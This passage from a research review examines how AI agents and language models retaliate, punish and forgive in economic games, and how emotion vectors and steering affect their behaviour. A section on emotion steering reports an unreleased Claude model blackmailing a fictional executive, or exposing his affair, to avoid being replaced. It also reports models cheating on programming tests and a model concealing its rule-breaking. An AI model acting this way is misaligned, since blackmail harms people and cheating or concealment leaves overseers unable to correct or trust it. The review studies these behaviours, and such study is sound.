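| Hughes and colleagues | Loses 1 point, but feels less of the envy penalty | The envy term | Whom to fine, and when |
| Köster and colleagues | Gains 15 for hitting a marked player | The rules, the marks and the bounty | To hit marked players and avoid being marked |
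| Schmid and colleagues | Receives the fine | The transfer of the fine | Which action to penalise |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Loses 3 or gains 2 for punishing a defector | The payment and the reputation scores | To punish for a gain of 2 but not at a loss of 3 |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Loses time, but gets a bonus for agreeing with the group | The bonus | What the group punishes, and how to enforce it |
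| Tang and colleagues | Pays the cost of the fine | The formula that decides when to punish | Which actions are harmful, and how to avoid fines |
| Chiva Gil | Gains by defecting | The reputations | To refuse partners in bad standing |

Rewarding agents for punishing also undermines one test for revenge, which is whether an agent keeps punishing when it can no longer influence anyone. An agent that earns 15 points for every marked player it hits would keep punishing in the last second of the last game, simply for the points.

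### Punishing a remembered individual

No experiment here shows an agent punishing a particular individual for a past wrong after punishment has stopped being useful. Most of the designs give this behavior little chance to appear. In Köster and colleagues' game, a single hit from any player erases the mark. The part of Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents that decides whether to punish receives only the two players' latest moves. Cooperation became less likely when it also received the players' reputations.

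The agents trained by Köster and colleagues and by Vinitsky and colleagues had networks with a memory for earlier moments in a game, so they could in principle have remembered a wrong and responded to it later. But neither team tested whether an agent treated a past offender differently from another player whose current state was the same.

Hughes and colleagues' envious agents come closest to holding a grudge in one respect, because they could see a running total of each player's recent rewards and so might keep targeting a player for a while after it stopped picking too many apples. But the total fades, and a player who had earned the same amount fairly would be just as much of a target.

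Tang and colleagues' agents record how often each individual has defected, but they use this record in the opposite way to a grudge. The more often punishment has failed to reduce an offender's defections, the less likely the agent is to punish that offender again. The probability of punishment is 1 minus the share of past periods in which it failed, so if it failed in three periods out of four, the agent punishes the next offence with a probability of 1/4.

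## How language models respond to being wronged in games

The reinforcement learners in the last two sections had to learn from their rewards whether to retaliate. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, including textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma, so it may retaliate in the first game it plays, even though its weights stay fixed during play. In experiments, most models retaliate when a partner defects, and they differ much more in when they stop. Their motive is hard to identify because defecting against an offender usually also earns them points.

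### One defection and no forgiveness

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against other models and some simple programs. Each round, GPT-4 received the rules in words, the number of rounds, and a record of the earlier moves and scores. Players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0.

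GPT-4 played ten rounds with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. With a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds. The two programs' moves differed only in the first round, so GPT-4 treated them differently because of that single defection.

These are the moves of grim trigger, and they scored well here. GPT-4 got 0 points in one round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90, whereas retaliating once and then cooperating would have given it 74. Constant defection was also the only equilibrium, because the last round was known. But maximizing points doesn't fully explain GPT-4's play. It scored only 80 against the program that always cooperated, and defecting in the last round alone would have raised that to 82. In further tests, GPT-4 did not change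 its behaviour in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round.

The refusal to forgive persisted through most changes to how the games were presented. Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options, lengthened the games, added cover stories, and stated the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points. Across the different labels and currencies, both players cooperated in at most a tenth of the rounds, except in two versions that used coins.

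Akata and colleagues changed GPT-4's behaviour by telling it about the other player. When told in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which maximised its points. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the defection. People also forgive more readily when they are told this. Forgiving makes sense in a long game with errors because it prevents feuds, but in a ten-round game with a known end it only lowered GPT-4's score. The hint therefore seems to have made GPT-4 forgive without calculating whether forgiving would raise its score.

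GPT-4's treatment of the two programs resembles a grudge. It could also have been caution, since a player that has defected once may do so again, but by the tenth round the offender had cooperated eight times in a row. Defecting also benefited GPT-4, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have kept punishing the offender if doing so had left it worse off.

### How later models retaliate

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models played the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The models did not know which round would be the last, but they knew the probability that the match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase.

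In the final tournament, small models from three companies played against each other, a random player, and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 9 per cent of the time in the round after a partner exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 63 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

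These rates can vary between tournaments. In an earlier tournament with the same chance of ending, where most opponents were classic strategies, GPT-4o mini forgave only 16 per cent of the time. A plausible reason for the difference is that partners in the final tournament cooperated more, so a defection more often followed a mostly cooperative record.

The three chances of a match ending correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. In theory, threats can keep both players cooperating in every round only if the discount factor is at least 1/2, so calculating players could sustain cooperation in the first two cases but not in the third. Gemini followed this pattern, cooperating 85, 77 and 2 per cent of the time overall. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88, 87 and 96 per cent of the time, and died out in the tournament with the shortest matches. Most of Gemini's defections in that tournament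 were not retaliation, because it defected before anyone had wronged it.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described each possible outcome of the previous round and asked the models for their next move, 50 times per outcome. This tested the models' responses to every outcome, including those that might not occur in a real match. The researchers called the options L and R and did not name the game. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

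| Model | After its partner exploited it | After it exploited its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 |

Four of the five models always retaliated. If a partner defects once and then cooperates, Claude defects once in response and then returns to cooperating, because it always cooperates after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. GPT-4o keeps defecting, as GPT-4 did in Akata and colleagues' experiment. Gemini almost always keeps defecting too.

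The second column can't show whether a model holds a grudge, however, because the models saw only the last round. When Gemini kept exploiting a cooperative partner, it had no record of who had defected first. Its behaviour was close to a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that has just earned a high payoff and changes one that has earned a low payoff. A player following this rule keeps exploiting a cooperative partner because doing so keeps earning a high payoff.

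Claude's single retaliation is slightly too mild to deter a calculating opponent. Claude cooperates again after a round in which both defect, so an opponent that always defects gets 5, then 1, then 5 again, for an average of 3 per round. Cooperating throughout earns the same average, but if the game has any chance of ending, the defector does a little better because its 5 comes first. Claude alternates between 0 and 1 against such an opponent. Even so, Claude's strategy came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated from the five models' strategies.

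### Apologies and compensation

Instrumental punishment should end once an offender makes amends. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether it does in newer models, using apologies and payments. They described a round of the prisoner's dilemma to two copies of the same model, let each copy send an apology of up to 30 words, showed the messages to both, and asked for their next moves. The scores were penalties, so a copy that exploited the other got 0 and its victim got 10. The study covered 8,640 encounters.

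GPT-5.5 almost always apologised after exploiting its partner, and in 96 per cent of those cases it cooperated in the next round. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 99 per cent of such cases. GPT-5.5 victims cooperated after an apology only 66 per cent of the time, and Gemini victims only 46 per cent. The rate was 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 victims and 21 per cent for Mistral Large 3 victims.

Models often defected after sending conciliatory messages, but some did so far more than others. Mistral was the clearest case: in the version without earlier history, after one copy had exploited the other, both victim and exploiter apologised and then defected in all 30 trials. Claude offenders cooperated after 73 per cent of their apologies, compared with 41 per cent of the time when they didn't apologise. An apology from Claude was therefore a useful but unreliable sign that it would cooperate. GPT-5.5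 and Gemini offenders apologised too often to compare their behaviour with and without an apology.

In a second experiment, an apologising copy could also take over some of its victim's penalty. A transfer of 5 points would leave both with 5. After exploiting a partner:

- GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of 30 trials, 4.4 points on average, and both copies cooperated in all 29.
- Gemini paid in 8 trials, 5 points on average, and both cooperated in all 8. When it apologised without paying, the victim often defected.
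- Claude paid in 14 trials, and both cooperated in only 3 of them, compared with 9 of the 16 trials in which it apologised without paying.
- Mistral paid in all 30 trials. The offender cooperated in 18 of them, but the victim cooperated in only one.

The Gemini victims come closest to behaving like the people who wanted wrongdoers to repay what they had taken. They often kept defecting after an apology alone, but always cooperated after repayment. However, only eight trials included repayment, and because the offenders chose when to repay, those trials may have differed from the rest in other ways.

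Mistral, on the other hand, looks unforgiving when it is the victim, though some of this may be confusion about the game. Ufeoshi and colleagues found messages in which Claude and Mistral recommended the defecting option as the cooperative one. A victim that makes this mistake could defect while trying to make peace. Researchers could separate confusion from unwillingness to forgive by checking, before any apology is sent, whether each model can say which option helps its partner.

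### The same board with a different past

Jain and Kumar's Ludo experiment is the most direct test for a grudge among these studies. They showed the models each of 40 positions twice, once with the note "No prior conflicts noted" and once with a story in which an opponent had captured one of the model's pieces and sent it back to the start.

The next table shows how often the story changed a model's move and how often the model made a retaliatory capture with and without it.

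| Model | Moves that changed | Retaliatory captures without the story | Retaliatory captures with the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 33% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 20% | 73% | 78% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% | 33% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 57% | 57% |

Gemma and Llama-4-Scout captured most often after being wronged, but they captured almost as often when nobody had wronged them, so their capture rates alone don't show that they were the most vengeful. Jain and Kumar point out that many of the retaliatory moves were probably good moves anyway, so they prefer to measure the story's effect on a model by the share of its moves that changed.

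That measure has the opposite fault, because it counts every change, including those that were not towards retaliation. Qwen-Plus changed about 13 of its 40 moves, but its retaliatory captures rose by only about five. At most nine of the 13 changes can have been towards retaliation, and in that case the other four must have gone the other way. DeepSeek-Chat changed about eight moves, and its retaliatory captures rose by about two. Some of the effect may well be a grudge, but much of it seems to be a general disturbance from the added sentence.

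A control with an irrelevant story would have helped to separate the two, but Jain and Kumar did not include one. They also give no confidence intervals, and with 40 positions, a rise of two or five captures could be due to chance.

Prudence is a less likely explanation here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Most players capture when the dice allow it, so an opponent that captured a piece earlier is only slightly more dangerous than any other. Prudence is still a possible explanation, though, because in some of the stories the opponent had passed up a safer move to make the capture, which suggests an aggressive player.

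Pal and colleagues obtained a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma when they described the last two rounds to the models instead of one. If both players had cooperated in the last round, Gemini, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama always cooperated, whatever had happened in the round before. Only Claude still defected if its partner had exploited it in that earlier round, even though it had ended quarrels after one retaliation in the first experiment.

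This defection looks like a grudge, but it may be Claude's usual single retaliation, delayed by a round. In the history that Claude received, it had cooperated straight after being exploited, so the wrong was still unpunished. Claude's own strategy would never produce this history, because it always defects immediately after a partner exploits it, so the response can be seen only if an experimenter writes the history. To distinguish late retaliation from a grudge, an experimenter could give Claude a longer history in which it had already retaliated and the partner had then cooperated for many rounds.

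### Paying to punish

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) included one-off games that test whether a model would accept a loss to hurt an offender, which the prisoner's dilemma cannot show. When another player had not cooperated with it, GPT-4o accepted a loss to punish that player in 13 of 100 trials, DeepSeek-V3 did so in 90, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in all 100.

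The models could not benefit from this punishment in a later round, so it was not instrumental in the ordinary sense. Participants in Crockett and colleagues' experiment also punished when they had nothing to gain. But a model may treat a one-off game as it would a repeated one, or respond as people in such stories usually do. A stricter test would hide the punishment from the offender and require the model to give up more to punish.

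When the offender had wronged somebody else, GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials. The chimpanzees showed the opposite pattern, retaliating for thefts from themselves and ignoring thefts from others. A vengeful agent should punish at least as often when it is the victim as when somebody else is. The two games are described differently, so wording may explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o's behaviour looks more like enforcing a norm of fairness than avenging an injury.

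In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. The smallest share that GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 would accept averaged about 10 per cent, or $1 out of $10. People often reject larger offers.

Li and Shirado also compared these models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four model families they tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's o1 cooperated in 16. Cooperation fell from 96 trials to 3 with the corresponding Gemini models.

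Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. OpenAI's o1 punished players who wronged it in 4 trials and players who wronged others in 59, compared with 13 and 98 for GPT-4o. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less in both games. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less when they were the victims but more when another player was. They also required larger offers in the ultimatum game, where DeepSeek's minimum was 22 per cent.

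In the OpenAI and Gemini results, more reasoning reduced punishment in one-off games. This suggests that the punishment did not come from calculating payoffs, since punishing in such games only loses the punisher points.

In repeated games, models also retaliated by withdrawing their help. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. GPT-4o started by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, and its contributions fell further in groups with more copies of o1. In groups with two of each, contributions settled below 50 per cent. GPT-4o's withdrawal harmed the other copy of GPT-4o as well as the free-riders, as Boyd and Richerson's argument about groups would predict.

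In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let players reward as well as punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round they could join a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend 1 token either to give another player 1 token or to take 3 away. In an earlier experiment with people, the ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66. Among the models, it was 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.06 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, and it rounded to zero for GPT-4o.

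GPT-4o, which had punished almost every offender against a third party in Li and Shirado's game, hardly punished at all when it could reward cooperators instead, so its willingness to punish depends strongly on its other options. The reasoning models' ratios ranged from 0.08 to 0.88, and most were higher than those of the ordinary models. The finding that reasoning models punish less therefore holds for the OpenAI and Gemini models in one-off games, but not in general. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the players new identifiers in each round, so no model could have targeted a particular offender across rounds.

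People punished for free-riding sometimes retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. Teo (2026) looked for this behaviour in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Groups of four small Qwen 2.5 models played ten rounds of a public goods game in which a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every model size, from −0.13 to +0.12.

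This is weak evidence against retaliation because the models had little information to act on. Punishment was anonymous, and the prompt that asked whom to punish listed the current round's contributions but not the punishments the model had received. Even a very vengeful player would show almost no correlation under those conditions. Teo's program also recorded a zero whenever it could not read a model's answer, which would have hidden some punishment.

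In the same experiment, three of the six model sizes tended to punish the players who had contributed most, and two of those three did so in the first round. People sometimes punish high contributors out of revenge, but that can't explain the first-round pattern, because no one had been punished yet. The largest model mostly punished low contributors. The option to punish did not raise contributions at any model size. By the last round it had lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas in people it raised them by about 12.

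None of these studies varied how much of its payoff a model had to give up to punish another player within a game, so they don't show whether models, like people, punish less when they have to give up more.

### Calculation, imitation or wording

A model that retaliates may be calculating which move gives it the highest payoff, repeating what people have written about well-known games, or reacting to particular words in the prompt. Experiments can partly separate these explanations by changing the payoffs while keeping the wording the same, or the reverse.

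Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs by raising a number x from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. Two cooperators got 10 each, two defectors got x each, and if only one player defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. Against a player like Claude that retaliates for only one round, an opponent that always defects alternates between getting 10 + x and x, an average of 5 + x per round. When x is above 5, this is more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. A calculating player should therefore punish more severely at high values of x.

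GPT-4o and Gemini changed how they retaliated as the stakes rose. At low values of x, both played win-stay, lose-shift, which also cooperates with a constant defector every second round. At high values, both switched to versions of grim trigger. Claude kept its single retaliation at every value below 10, even though at x = 8 an opponent that always defected would average 13 per round and Claude would average 4. Claude's retaliation therefore looks like a fixed habit.

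When Pal and colleagues raised the chance of the game ending from 1 to 50 per cent, Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less, which fits calculation, but Claude did not change. GPT-4o switched from grim trigger to a milder strategy when the prompt gave even a 1 per cent chance of ending, which hardly changes the incentives. In games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round, but the other four models cooperated to the end and gave up points they could have taken without risking retaliation.

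Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that imitation does not explain the models' moves, because a model cannot look up the right move when a match has a random length and its opponents include other language models, which the literature on the game does not cover. They also collected nearly 32,000 of the models' explanations for their moves. In a sample of these, Google's models mentioned the game's length about 95 per cent of the time and OpenAI's models 76 per cent.

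This argument has two weaknesses. The advice to defect when a game is likely to end soon is also in the textbooks, so a model could apply it without working anything out. The models' explanations also don't show what caused their moves. In one case, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance that the match was about to end, then cooperated to build trust.

Neutral labels reduce the influence of famous games but don't remove it, since the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also well known. But a match between a model's moves and a named strategy is only weak evidence of imitation, because there are just 16 fixed ways of responding to the four outcomes of the last round, and researchers have named several of them. Pal and colleagues' questions about the last two rounds are a better test, because much less has been written about strategies that depend on two rounds. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still gave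 answers that form a cooperative equilibrium, while Gemini and Llama did not.

Teo concludes that models recognise the type of game and retrieve a general way of playing it. The largest Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, as the folk theorem would suggest. But it kept contributing when the prompt announced the final round, so it apparently applied the rule that open-ended games favour cooperation without working out what to do at the end of a finite one. GPT-5 defected in the last round, which shows that some larger models can work this out.

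A single sentence in the prompt can remove a model's retaliation or replace it with unprovoked defection. Pal and colleagues' original prompt already defined a model's reward as its total number of points, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost constantly. "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally, even with a partner that had just exploited it.

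The emotional tone of the word used for a sanction does not seem to determine how models respond to it. Teo described the same sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or a number of points. Contributions varied with the label, but harsher words did not consistently raise or lower them. At the second-largest model size, the average contribution in the last round was 10.7 tokens with "punishment", 10.3 with "deduction" and 5.9 with "points".

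No single explanation fits every model. Calculation explains much of what Gemini and GPT-5 did, as well as GPT-4o's response to changed payoffs, but it does not explain Claude Sonnet 4's fixed pattern of retaliating once, the effect of telling GPT-4 about mistakes, or paying to punish in one-off games.

A better experiment would use unfamiliar payoffs and neutral labels, vary the payoffs enough to change which punishment is best, and repeat every game in several wordings. A model that calculates the best punishment would switch at the same payoffs in every wording. A model that imitates textbook examples would play well only in games that resemble them. If wording is the main cause of a model's choices, its answers would differ more between two descriptions of the same game than between two different games described alike.

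## Emotion representations in language models and their effect on punishment

A language model that retaliates may be calculating, imitating or reacting to wording, and it may also contain something that works like anger. Language models have no social emotions as defined earlier, because they did not evolve. But they learned to predict text written by people who do have them, and an internal representation of anger makes it easier to predict what an angry person will write next.

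A model could represent anger, meaning that it has an internal pattern that occurs with anger in the text it reads or writes. That pattern could also drive the model's behavior, which would make it a functional emotion. The model could also feel angry. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A novelist can represent a character's rage without acting on it, and a program could act on a stored "anger" number without feeling anything.

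### How researchers find a direction for anger

A language model turns each word or piece of a word it reads or writes into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer of the network. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, has 60 layers and uses a list of 5,376 numbers at each. A direction, or vector, is another list of the same length.

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion, fed the stories back to it, and recorded its activations.

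*Gemotions*, an unofficial replication on Gemma 4, describes the later steps. It used 1,000 stories for each emotion, none of which was allowed to name the emotion. The replicators averaged the activations over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common. The resulting emotion vectors could still reflect topic or style, so the replicators also recorded activations on 1,200 emotionless dialogues, found the main directions in which these activations varied, and removed those directions from the vectors.

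Suppose the activations were only two numbers. If they average (5, 7) on angry stories and (2, 6) on all stories, the difference is (3, 1). If the emotionless dialogues differ mainly in the second number, that number probably reflects topic or style, so the researcher replaces it with 0 and keeps (3, 0) as the anger vector. To measure anger in a new passage, the researcher multiplies its activations by the vector, number by number, and adds the results. To steer the model towards anger, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes.

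Anthropic checked that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user told Claude how much Tylenol they had taken, and only the dose changed between versions. The dose ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The "angry" vector became active when someone asked for help increasing engagement among young, low-income users who spent heavily. So the pattern that accompanies anger in stories also appears when someone asks Claude to help harm other people.

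In Gemma, "vengeful", "vindictive" and "spiteful" fell into a group with "defiant" and "stubborn", while "angry" and "furious" were in another. This resembles Sell's distinction between anger and hatred, but the grouping may reflect only how the stories portrayed these emotions.

These results are good evidence that the models represent anger. They don't show that a model is in an angry state, because the same vectors track the emotions of people and fictional characters. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, an account by the Stanford neuroscience laboratory Luo Lab, notes that Claude represented the emotions of different characters in a text separately. To find out whether a representation drives behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what the model does.

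### Blackmail and the effect of strong anger

Anthropic did this in a test where the model works as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The model learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and says that the released version rarely blackmails.

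Without steering, the early version blackmailed in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* gives the rates as 72 per cent with "desperate" steering and zero with "calm" steering. These two figures are less certain, because Anthropic's summary gives only the 22 per cent rate and the direction of both changes.

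Moderate steering towards anger also made blackmail more frequent. With strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. Blackmail, like the threats in the folk theorem, benefits whoever makes the threat only if they don't have to carry it out. Once everybody knew about the affair, the officer had no reason to cancel the replacement.

The model therefore did harm in a way that gave up the benefit of blackmail. Hirshleifer and Frank would expect something similar of an angry person, who carries out a threat even when there is no longer anything to gain. But the model's action may still have had an expected gain, since exposing the officer might have led the company to suspend him and delay the replacement. Another possible reason for the exposure is that employees ought to know.

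Strong steering may also have damaged the model's planning. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) found that at high steering strengths, a smaller model's stated reasons sometimes stopped matching its choices. A model that plans worse could give up its leverage by mistake rather than to hurt anyone.

A better test would make the replacement irreversible, so that exposing the affair could not prevent it. It would also give the model an equally damaging secret about an employee who had no part in the decision. If a strong anger vector led the model to expose the officer but not the other employee, that would look much more like revenge. If the model exposed both, the vector would be producing general aggression or poor judgement.

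Steering experiments show the effects of adding anger, but they don't show that anger caused the blackmail in runs without steering. In the run Anthropic describes, activation of the "desperate" vector spiked as the model wrote that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. The blackmail looks more like an attempt to avoid replacement than retaliation.

A model's tone is also a poor guide to these patterns. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Steering away from "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical. An anger-like pattern could likewise lead an agent to retaliate while it gives a level-headed explanation.

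The replication on Gemma is too weak to confirm the effect on blackmail. *Gemotions* reports blackmail in 86 of 100 runs without steering, 89 with added desperation, 82 with added calm and 91 with calm subtracted. These differences all go in the expected direction, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The rate without steering was already so high that adding desperation could not have raised it much. The replicators did not steer towards anger.

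The desperation pattern changes what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, so desperation is a functional emotion in that model. Anger probably is too, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic's summary gives no rates for either effect of the anger vector.

### Emotion or situation

The vectors might change behaviour without being representations of emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left or being watched, and then behaves as agents in such situations usually do. Because people describe situations in emotional language, a vector built from emotional stories would partly represent the situation.

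Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for pleasant emotions increased its destructive actions, while vectors for unpleasant emotions made it stop and reason before acting. Vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism, which aren't emotions, also restrained it. The restraining effect of unpleasant emotions seems to conflict with the finding that desperation leads to cheating. In Peiris's account, a confident agent with a clear path acts boldly, an agent with no acceptable option takes extreme measures, and a careful agent checks for risks.

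The conflict is less serious than it looks, because different unpleasant emotions can have different effects. Fear can make a person cautious, for example, while desperation can make the same person reckless. Peiris objects that such an explanation is hard to refute, but an explanation that can propose a new situation for every result is just as hard to refute. She suggests testing this by measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid its own rule-breaking. If the vectors stay flat while other measures of concealment are active, something outside them drives the behaviour.

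If Peiris is right, the "angry" vector may represent something like having been crossed by someone you can hurt. A model that recognised this situation could still retaliate, and steering it towards calm might change its tone without stopping the retaliation.

The dispute is about what drives behaviour. Settling it would not show whether the model feels anything, because a pattern that drives retaliation would have the same measurable effects either way. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels emotions.

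### Steering models in games

In games, too, emotional effects are hard to tell from a general disturbance. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 small models towards anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise in seven kinds of game. They measured how far each choice moved as a share of the available range, and also steered in random directions.

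Random vectors changed the models' choices about as much as emotion vectors did. When Llama 3.2 1B reasoned in writing before choosing, emotion vectors moved its choices by an average of 39 per cent of the range and random vectors by 40 per cent. Random vectors had a slightly larger effect in all 23 models when they reasoned this way. A large change after steering therefore does not by itself show that an emotion caused it. Anthropic's finding that the "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects is more convincing evidence of an emotional cause than its result for strong anger, which needs a comparison with other vectors of the same strength.

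Lin and colleagues also scored whether choices moved in the direction that studies of people predict. Random vectors scored close to zero. Emotion vectors scored higher in some models, especially when the model was deciding whether to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. Zamba2 2.7B scored 0.34 on that decision, while Gemma 3 4B scored slightly below zero. The scores combine all six emotions, so they don't isolate anger, but they suggest that emotion vectors can influence punishment in some models but not others.

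Even a clearly labelled vector can affect a model's words and choices differently. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from contrasting answers to written dilemmas, and described forgiveness partly as not holding grudges. They then tested the model in games where another player had wronged it. As they increased the steering, another model judged Qwen's answers to be more forgiving, but Qwen's choices became less forgiving in a trust game, a costly-punishment game and a game about choosing partners.

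In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about $30 of its $100. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and consider what it could gain by investing. The vector seems to have captured how people write about forgiveness rather than a tendency to forgive. An anger vector built from stories could have the same fault, so researchers should test whether it changes how the model treats an offender.

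### Asking models how they feel about unfairness

Psychologists can also ask a model to report an emotion and see whether it then punishes more. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people in a third-party punishment game. In each round, one player split 30 points with another, either equally or unequally, keeping at most 20. An observer with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every round involved new players, so the observer could not gain from deterring anyone.

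Liu and colleagues created the 4,068 agents by having four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) each play 1,017 characters. Each character had the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant. They therefore tested these four models thoroughly, but the number of agents doesn't show that the results apply to models in general.

All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models accepted an equal division but switched abruptly to punishing at 16 to 14, and more unequal divisions increased their punishment only slightly.

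The study also varied the price of punishing, which the earlier game experiments with language models had not done. People punished less as the price rose. The models' punishment depended less on price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was high. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the other two.

A very strong motive could explain why the models' punishment depended so little on how many points they had to give up, but the abrupt switch at a 16 to 14 division fits a fixed rule better, such as "punish any unequal division". Liu and colleagues mention a learned rule of this kind. The points also had no value for the models outside the game, whereas the human participants could exchange theirs for a little money.

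After seeing each division, participants rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was. The less pleasant the emotion, the more likely they were to punish. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people. All the models except GPT-3.5 reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting. These ratings show that the models connect unfairness, anger and punishment much as human writers do, but not that the models feel anything.

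To test for cause and effect, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking the models for ratings. Asking for an emotional rating increased punishment in people and in the models, by about the same amount in o3-mini as in people and by more in the other three models. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use emotion in their decisions, and say it rules out the possibility that the link between emotion and punishment was merely inherited from training text.

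The experiment does not rule that out. When a model rates its emotion as very unpleasant, the rating becomes part of the text from which it predicts its decision. In human writing, observers who say they are outraged by an unfair act often go on to condemn or punish it, so the rating alone could make punishment more likely. The question about emotion also suggests that the division is something to be upset about, which may cue a norm against unfairness.

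In a control with people, Liu and colleagues had a separate group solve simple sums and mark the answers on the same kind of grid, which did not increase punishment. They report no such control for the models, so some of the models' increase could come from having an extra task.

Researchers could replace a model's emotion rating with a false one to test whether punishment depends on an existing emotion or on the rating itself. If the model rated an unfair division as very unpleasant but punished less after researchers changed its answer to mildly pleasant, the written rating would be influencing the decision. They could also measure the anger vector before asking any question and see whether it predicts punishment when the model never gives a rating. If it did, that would be better evidence of a functional emotion, especially if lowering the vector then reduced punishment.

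### Anger with nobody to punish

If anger disturbed a model's decisions in general, it should affect them even in a task without other players. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* tested this with a gambling task in which a model repeatedly picks from four decks of cards. Two decks offer larger immediate gains but lose money in the long run. Before playing, each model imagined a scene that would arouse anger or another emotion, without naming the emotion.

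The induced emotions had no significant effect on the models' decisions on average, but anger had an effect in particular combinations of model and agent design. In one design, inducing anger made Qwen 2.5 7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. Neither change consistently led to better or worse choices afterwards.

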